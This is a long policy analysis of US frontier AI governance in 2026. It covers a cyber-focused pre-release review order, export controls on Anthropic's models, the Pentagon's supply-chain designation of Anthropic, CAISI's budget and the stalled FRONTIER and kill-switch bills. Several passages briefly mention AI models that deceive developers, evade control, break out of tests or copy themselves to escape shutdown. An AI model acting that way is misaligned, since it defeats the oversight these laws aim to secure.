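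A shorter review leaves less time to test a model and to fix the software flaws it finds. In April, a preview of Mythos found thousands of flaws previously unknown to the programs' makers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Such flaws have to be fixed before attackers have a similar tool. The order sets up a clearinghouse at the Treasury to coordinate the repairs, and the trusted partners can continue them after the government's 30 days end.

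### What the order leaves out

The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that fell below the cyber threshold would not qualify for the review even if it could help someone build a pathogen or deceived its developers. Developers can still let CAISI test for other dangers under separate voluntary agreements. The 30-day window also counts from a planned release, so it never applies to a model that a company keeps for its own research.

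Section 3 does not let the government block or delay a release, however badly a model does in the tests. Before the order was signed, people familiar with the draft said it did not settle what to do about a model judged dangerous, but put that question off, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The signed version does not answer it either. It also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as a law firm's analysis points out in Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

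The order does not mention open models, but its definition would cover any model above the threshold, so a developer that planned to give its model away could still volunteer. Sanger and Volz's claim that open models escape the review therefore needs some qualification. However, the procedure is designed for models released in stages, first to the government, then to partners and then to everyone else. A developer cannot take a model back once anyone can download it, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to hand its model to the NSA first.

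The same law firm sees the 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. A reasonable case for it is that the government sees the most capable hacking models early, the companies lose little time, and officials learn how to run such reviews before Congress makes them compulsory. Anthropic called the order "an important step", and OpenAI used nearly the same words.

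OpenAI thought the order asked too little of AI companies. On the day of the signing, it called for a binding national law with compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that a government role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already suing the administration over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

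### How officials have carried it out

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, restricting their supply to foreigners. This effectively took the models off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before they became available again, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

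On 26 June OpenAI presented GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days later, which was close to the 14 days the industry had asked for in May. Google said on 21 July that it had also given the government early access to its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

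*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. It describes the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other company. OpenAI may have agreed willingly, since it had supported the order from the start, but a request is harder to refuse when the government has just removed a competitor's product from sale.

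The article calls this a stark contradiction of the order's promise not to create compulsory licensing, but the legal position is less clear. The clause states only that nothing "in this section" authorizes such a requirement, and section 5 preserves all powers that agencies hold under other laws. Sacks' warning that a voluntary review would become compulsory was therefore at least partly right, but the compulsion came from export controls, which neither the clause nor the shorter window restricted.

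All of this happened before the framework existed. The 60 days ended on 1 August, and the White House says it met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The order makes the tests classified but not the framework, so officials chose to keep the framework private. Outsiders cannot check whether it was finished, and Forlini describes a White House meeting with companies on 4 August as a review of the "current draft".

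Reports also differ on who had seen it by then. Axios says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* says those companies and Meta had not yet seen its details on the day of the meeting. These reports could both be true if the draft changed. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) says the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement. Companies that were not invited must decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

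Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country cannot have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology. Some secrecy is justified, since publishing the tests would help developers train models to pass them and might show attackers what to look for. Keeping the confidentiality rules or the choice of partners secret is harder to defend. The secrecy also means the public cannot tell whether a new model has gone through the framework unless the developer or the government says so.

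Trump can lengthen, shorten or abolish the review without asking Congress. Once the new Congress begins in January, Democratic committee chairs can demand the framework and question officials about the export controls. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving presidents a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Such a law would create a power that neither version of the order included, but would also limit how a president could use it.

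## What federal agencies have the legal power and the staff to do

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls under existing law to effectively take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Agencies have still imposed no general safety duty on frontier developers, either because they lack the legal power and the staff or because nobody has told them to use what they have. Which explanation is right depends on the rule. With the president's support, agencies could probably demand much more information from developers, but they probably could not make every developer pass a safety test before releasing a model.

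### The powers that already exist

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president two relevant powers. The first power is to collect information, by regulation or subpoena, about industries that matter to national defense. Biden's 2023 order used this power to impose the duty to report, and Trump could restore that duty with his own order. But the government cannot use this power to stop a release. The second power is to make companies accept defense contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without usage restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It is unclear whether the act lets the government demand a product different from the one a company sells. Most of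 the act will lapse unless Congress renews it.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. In January 2024 the Biden administration used the act to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models, but it never finished the rule. The act is poorly suited to regulating an American company that trains a model in Texas for American users.

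Under a 2018 export control statute, the Commerce Department can require a license to send software or technical knowledge abroad, or to share it with a foreigner inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, and Congress exempted most such decisions from public comment and ordinary court review. Because frontier developers have foreign customers and foreign employees, a license requirement can stop a release in practice. But it would not stop a company from using a model internally with American staff, which is how an intelligence explosion could begin. The controls also generally do not cover software that a company has already published, so the government could not use them to recall an open model.

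The government can set conditions on what it buys. A president could, for example, tell agencies to buy AI only from developers that submit to outside audits. Developers could avoid this requirement by not selling to the government.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, such as false claims about safety, and against unfair ones. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. This definition might cover a model that emptied its users' bank accounts, but it is a poor fit for a danger that falls mostly on people who never bought the product.

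The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also order companies to file special reports even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law, as it did in September 2025 when it questioned seven companies about companion chatbots. It could use this power to request test results and incident records from frontier developers. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, though no findings appear to be public yet. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so he is unlikely to go far beyond what the White House wants.

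### What the courts would allow

An agency that based a general safety rule on a broad reading of one of these statutes would have to defend that reading in court, where judges have become much less receptive to broad readings.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use an old provision of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. A licensing requirement for frontier models would almost certainly count as major, and no existing statute clearly authorizes one. A reporting requirement would be a much smaller claim of power, and the Defense Production Act explicitly mentions collecting information. The Court has also read emergency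 powers narrowly, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorize tariffs.

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) removed another advantage agencies had. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find the agency's view persuasive. The case concerned a rule that made herring boats pay for observers on board, which is similar to making AI companies admit embedded evaluators. If the Commerce Department argued that "national defense" in the 1950 act covers the danger of an AI system escaping its developer, a judge who thought another reading was better would no longer have to accept the department's.

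Congress can largely solve both problems by writing a clear statute, but a statute cannot override the First Amendment, which limits how far government may compel speech. Courts usually let the government require companies to disclose plain facts about their products, but they are more skeptical of requirements to state a view on a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. How often an AI model broke out of a test looks like a fact, but an estimate of the probability that it will cause a catastrophe looks more like an opinion, because experts disagree so much about it. Requiring a confidential report to an agency would be easier to defend than requiring a public one.

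No court has ruled on a federal frontier safety rule, so the last column of this table is an estimate.

| Rule made without a new statute | Best existing basis | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports on tests and incidents | Defense Production Act; FTC special reports | Fair, if the agency ties its questions to the statute's purpose |
| Published assessments of catastrophic risk | No clear one | Poor: weak authority and a First Amendment challenge |
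| Safety tests before every release | No clear one; export controls could force them on one company at a time | Poor as a general rule |
| Limits on training or on the pace of development | No clear one | Very poor |

So the main reason there is no duty to report is that agencies have not been instructed to impose one. But they lack the legal power to require tests or limit the pace of AI development.

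### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Judges defer more to the executive branch when it invokes national security against a particular company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how quickly officials can find a legal tool when they want one, although their purpose was very different from safety regulation.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The Pentagon formally made the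 designation four days later.

The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes for the designation, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. One, section 3252 of title 10, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about adversaries sabotaging military computer systems. It allows the defense secretary to exclude a supplier from contracts for those systems. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the designation under this statute was unlawful. She found that the statute did not allow Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it.

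Lin also found that officials had not followed Pentagon regulations, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after the designation, Michael told the company by email that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. The government had already retreated from part of Hegseth's announcement. Its lawyers told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for non-Pentagon work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

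The other statute, section 4713 of title 41, is part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains and allows a faster procedure in urgent national security cases. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation made under this statute. The court weighed possible financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. The judges said they did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the separate designation.

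This ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided on the request by early December.

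The episode suggests that the executive branch is not helpless. Officials found two statutes within days, and one of the designations has survived so far. But these statutes only let the government refuse to buy from a company, not require a developer to look for dangerous capabilities. The June export controls are a closer precedent for safety regulation, because the government worked with Anthropic on its models' security before the models returned to the market.

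The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage some safeguards. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considers authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Training a model to refuse help with a pathogen uses much the same methods as training it to refuse surveillance work. The ruling does not prohibit either kind of training, but a developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to train its models to refuse less.

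### CAISI's money and people

Even a modest duty to report needs officials who can tell whether a test result is alarming. In the federal government, this is mainly the job of CAISI, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to new models before and after release. CAISSI cannot order a developer to hand over a model, and it cannot stop a release.

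The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If an engineer cost $250,000 a year with overheads, the center's budget would pay for 40 engineers and leave nothing for computing. Private developers can outbid the government for almost any of these engineers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that Arvind Raman, the head of the center's parent institute, took over as acting director. The center has also stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress began asking why the center's reports on the safety of AI systems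 no longer appeared.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News reports that some critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to Trump could bring the center more money. Both could happen. Outsiders will find it very hard to tell whether anyone has changed the center's conclusions as long as it publishes nothing.

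A House draft of June 2026 proposed $300 million for the center over three years, or $100 million a year, which is ten times its present budget and somewhat more than the British institute gets. On 25 June the House Science Committee also advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A commerce secretary could then no longer close it by memo. But even if Congress authorizes the money, it has to provide it through a separate appropriations act.

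More funding would pay for better tests, but it would not give an agency the power to require them. The British institute also depends on developers' cooperation, which is why Anthropic could decline to submit its latest model for testing before release.

### Congress's missing advisers

Congress once had its own technical experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office employed about 140 permanent staff and wrote some 750 studies for committees on subjects from missile defense to genetic testing. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw it. After Republicans won both houses in 1994, they cut the office's funding, then about $22 million a year, and it closed in 1995.

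Members of Congress now rely on a technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, and on whatever agencies, companies and advocacy groups choose to tell them. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI, because the companies hold most of the evidence and CAISI has stopped publishing its share. Speaker Johnson says that Congress should not write rules it does not yet understand, but Congress is partly responsible for that lack of understanding. An advisory office could have told members which tests existed in 2024 and what a duty to report them would cost, though it would not have settled the dispute over extinction.

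Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it only needs to fund the office to reopen it. House appropriators approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget did not include the money. From January the Democrats will write the spending bills in both houses and could seek money for both the office and CAISI. Like a safety law, spending bills normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. But they have to pass in some form every year, which gives the majority more bargaining power.

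## How AI bills stall in Congress

Congress could give agencies the powers they lack, but no bill imposing a safety duty on frontier developers appears to have passed either house by early December 2026. This is partly because few bills on any subject become law. In recent years, Congress has enacted only one or two of every hundred bills introduced. Committee chairs, the leaders of either house and the president can each stop a bill.

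### Where a bill can stop

A House bill goes first to the committees that handle its subjects. Each chair decides whether to hold a hearing, where witnesses testify, and a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House. The speaker then decides whether the House votes on it.

The Senate can pass a bill in minutes by unanimous consent, but any senator can block this by objecting. The bill's supporters then need floor time from the majority leader and 60 votes for cloture. Both houses have to pass the same text before it goes to the president.

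| Stage | Who can stop the bill | An AI bill that stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Several chairs, if the bill covers many subjects | Great American AI Act (2026), until its sponsors split it up |
| Hearing | Committee chair | FRONTIER Act (2026), apparently |
| Markup | Chair, or a majority of the committee | American Privacy Rights Act (2024), whose early drafts had rules for algorithms |
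| House floor | Speaker | Other parts of the Great American AI Act (2026) |
| Senate floor | Majority leader | Thune-Klobuchar bill (2024) |
| Unanimous consent | Any senator | Two bills on AI fakes in election campaigns (2024) |
| Cloture | 41 senators | Apparently none on frontier safety |
| Agreement between the houses | Either house, or the negotiators | Gain AI Act on chip sales (2025) |
| Veto | The president, unless two-thirds of each house override him | None |

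No veto has killed an AI bill, but a threatened veto can still stop one in committee, because leaders rarely give floor time to a bill they expect to fail later.

House members can bypass a committee chair and the speaker with a discharge petition, but it needs 218 signatures, and the bill must first have spent 30 legislative days in committee. Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 die and must be reintroduced. The president can also block a bill that reaches him in the last days of a Congress by not signing it.

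### The efforts of 2023 and 2024

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried to speed up legislation by working outside the committees. Between September and December 2023 he held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" where senators heard from executives such as Altman and Musk, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. One forum dealt with "doomsday scenarios". In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research. It contained no bill on catastrophic risk and left the drafting to the committees.

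In the House, a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, published its report in December 2024. It made 89 recommendations and favored small steps, with existing agencies regulating AI in their own fields. That Congress ended less than three weeks later. Both efforts educated members, and Obernolte later wrote the most detailed frontier safety bill in the House, but neither effort produced a bill for Congress to vote on.

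### From one bill to eleven

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an AI bill that overrode state laws, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan, who wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On 4 June 2026 they and four colleagues released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft.

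The draft covered research funding, school curricula, teacher training, workforce programs, cybersecurity and rules for frontier models. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Adding subjects to a bill can attract supporters but can also bring in unrelated disputes. For example, the draft would have renewed a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Objections to the agency that helps run the information-sharing program had already held up a long-term renewal, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

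Most early opposition was to the override of state laws. Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Eighteen months earlier, Lieu and Obernolte had signed the same task force report. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies.

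The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. Over the summer, the House Science Committee approved the ones assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. That bill still went to two committees, Energy and Commerce and, for some provisions, Science (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

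### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
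| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from models used internally |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed verification organization that reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are adequate |

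The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An official can therefore support the bill without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

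Under the bill, an outside auditor checks each year whether a company followed its own framework, and an outside verification organization assesses whether the framework is good enough. The White House Accord includes only the first check. The bill also covers models that a company uses only internally, which Trump's voluntary 30-day review does not.

The verification organization's standard requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the audit depends on disputed probabilities. If one verifier puts the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe at 1%, the expected harm is $1 trillion. If another puts it at 0.001%, the expected harm is $1 billion, and the same model might pass. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that developers, who have a strong incentive to release a model, would make this judgment first when they decide whether to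 release it.

If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend its training, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, but could be renewed on fresh findings. The company could ask for a hearing and challenge a final order in court.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, these orders would also be the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI argues that using old powers against frontier developers without due process is a serious problem that Congress should fix quickly. The bill would fix only part of it, because a president who wanted to restrict a model for another reason, such as keeping it from foreign adversaries,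 could still use export controls, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June.

| Violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Breaking the reporting, audit or verification rules | $1 million per violation per day |
| Operating without registering | $10,000 per day |
| Violating an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day |
| Willfully violating an emergency order | Also a $1 million criminal fine, 10 years in prison, or both |

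The June draft had the same $1 million daily fine. State laws cap total liability at between $1 million and $3 million, according to *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

The bill has some weaknesses that the committees could fix. A new under secretary of commerce could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so if better methods allowed a dangerous model to be trained with fewer operations, the law would not cover that model. The bill also requires developers to report any loss of control but does not define the term, so a developer that switched off a runaway model after two days could argue that it had never lost control.

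The bill would also take effect slowly, though Amodei warned in September about a danger 6 to 12 months away. If Trump signed it on 31 December 2026, large developers would have until the end of 2027 to publish their frameworks. The rules for licensing verification organizations would be due in late June 2027, and the largest developers could have another year after the first license was issued to hire a licensed organization. Even if the department met every deadline, outside verification might not begin until mid-2028.

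### The hearing and vote that did not happen

Obernolte told a conference on 17 September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. He said the pieces of the original package could then be recombined into a single bill for a House vote in December. By 4 December there was no sign that the hearing had taken place, and the House had not voted on the bill.

The House had recessed in mid-September until after the election. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and 106 Democratic colleagues asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, according to Saxena. Johnson kept to the schedule.

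After the election, the sponsors no longer agreed on the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force, but that she had not released the full text by 29 November. The new version would also expand incident reporting and cover recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

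Trahan had little reason to accept a compromise in December when a Democratic House might pass a stronger bill in January. Obernolte had less reason to help her, since he had supported federal rules partly to replace state ones. A chair is unlikely to schedule a hearing on a bill whose two authors disagree. The new version may be better policy, but it could lose Republican votes it would need in the Senate.

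Lack of time only partly explains why AI bills stalled, because the same lame-duck session passed a broad law on energy permits. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026).

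That committee, which also has the FRONTIER Act, had spent much longer on permits. In *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Rules Committee Hearing on Permitting Reform Legislation*, its chair, Brett Guthrie, counted 18 hearings and 81 witnesses on permitting during this Congress. The FRONTIER Act was four months old and had apparently received no hearings. The permitting law also had the president's support, and it removed burdens from companies instead of adding them.

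### The Senate bill and the kill switches

Senators John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced an AI bill in November 2023. It dealt mainly with risky uses of AI, such as those in critical infrastructure, and would have required companies to assess those risks and certify that they met federal standards. The Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

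In September 2026 Thune and Klobuchar were revising the bill with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. Unnamed sources told Politico that draft versions would make AI companies legally responsible for reducing the harms of their models, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Politico reported in a headline on 11 September that the bill's path forward remained unclear.

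By then Thune was majority leader and controlled the Senate's schedule, and Cruz ran the committee that would handle the bill, so procedure alone cannot explain the impasse. The three senators either could not agree on a text or doubted they could get 60 votes and the president's signature. In January Thune will lose control of the schedule to Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as their leader on 1 December.

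Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of advanced AI systems to maintain a way to shut them down and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The idea is easy to explain to voters, but a switch works only if someone notices the problem in time and the system has not copied itself elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act would also give similar emergency powers to a different department, so Congress would have to reconcile the two bills. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, separately tried to pass a kill-switch law, also without success.

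### The dispute over a select committee

A select committee on AI might avoid the need to divide a bill among eight committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, declined in October to rule one out. By November some Democrats due to lead committees were working against the idea because a new panel would take over part of their jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who had supported a joint committee of both houses, lost the leadership contest to Schumer, who has not given his view.

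The committee leaders have some good arguments against a new panel. Their committees have experienced staff and write the laws that govern the agencies involved, and a new panel would need months to hire people. But the leaders also gain attention, donations and influence from controlling a major subject, so they have a personal interest in opposing one.

A select committee's value depends on its powers. In 2007, Speaker Nancy Pelosi created one on global warming over the objections of John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee. Under a compromise, the panel could hold hearings but not write legislation, so climate bills still had to go through the standing committees.

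In 2002, by contrast, the House let a select committee combine the work of a dozen committees into the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security. Bush signed the bill about five months after the House set up the select committee. A committee like Pelosi's could investigate AI companies and educate members, but only one like the 2002 committee would make it easier to pass an AI law.

### Why the Take It Down Act passed

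Congress has passed one significant law on harm from AI, the Take It Down Act of 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

Even this bill failed once. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in December 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it, and the Senate passed it again in February 2025. The House approved it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it in May.

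The Take It Down Act addressed a harm that had already happened, so lawmakers did not have to judge how likely it was. Teenage girls came to Washington and described how classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. The law placed duties on people who publish such images and on the platforms that host them, not on the developers of AI models, and several large platforms supported it. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, so its sponsors did not have to fear a veto.

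Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid trouble. But almost no members wanted to vote against a bill meant to help victims, and it was narrow enough to stay clear of other disputes.

A frontier AI bill limited to incident reporting could copy some of this. It would be short, cost companies little and involve fewer committees than the June draft. But it would be meant mostly to protect people whom no AI system has yet harmed, and it would still need support from the president or a large number of Republicans.

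### The votes in the new Congress

Lau and colleagues' count of at least 259 to 173 in the House leaves three seats uncounted. The 56 Senate Democrats include independents who sit with them. If every member votes and all Democrats support a bill, the numbers are:

| Vote | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
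| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

In the House, Democratic leaders could lose 41 of their own members and still pass a bill without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need seven Republicans to end debate if three Democrats opposed the bill. Ending debate, known as cloture, normally takes 60 votes regardless of how many senators are present, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting, so absences lower the number of votes needed.

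The 31 House Republicans would be about 18% of their party's members, and the 11 senators would be a quarter of theirs. That many Republicans rarely vote to override a president of their own party. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but a bill passed on Democratic votes alone could not survive a veto.

Without Trump's agreement, the best chance of enacting a reporting duty may be to attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass. Congress overrode only one veto in Trump's first term, his December 2020 veto of the yearly defense bill. He objected partly because the bill did not repeal a law that protects internet platforms from lawsuits, but many Republicans voted to override because they wanted what was in it. The new Congress will write its first defense bill in 2027, and a reporting duty in that bill would be harder for Trump to veto than one on its own. Negotiators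 could still drop it from the final text, as they did with the Gain AI Act in 2025.

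## Divisions between and within the parties, and what voters want

Democrats will need at least four Senate Republicans to end debate on a safety bill in 2027. At least five Republicans in the outgoing Senate have sponsored or helped draft one, but they worked on different bills for different reasons. Democrats are divided too, mainly over whether to ban the most powerful systems or inspect them. In September Basu called the Democrats "as conflicted on AI as a party could be".

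### Republicans

Most Republican leaders follow Trump, who wants to build quickly, regulate little and beat China. He told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Speaker Johnson thinks lawmakers instinctively respond to problems with "red tape and hyper regulation", according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies to meet and agree on an approach to safety. Republicans can favor little regulation without denying the danger, because they can say the companies should deal with it.

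Republican populists distrust technology companies more than they distrust regulation. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told the Associated Press that Congress needed to protect working people, children online and people threatened by data centers, and that frontier models must not "blow up the internet and/or the world". In September he opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. On 15 September 2026 he and Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont progressive, both called for restrictions on AI, speaking separately at a Washington conference. They have also allied against data centers, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

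Populists are therefore more willing than most Republicans to put duties on developers. But a bill that deals only with catastrophic risk leaves out most of what Hawley listed.

Defenders of state authority care more about which level of government regulates. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a group that promotes marriage and family life, told NPR that Congress had "fiddled under the influence of big tech lobbyists" while Texas, Florida and Utah acted. A Republican who agrees with him could support a strict state law and still vote against a federal law that would replace it.

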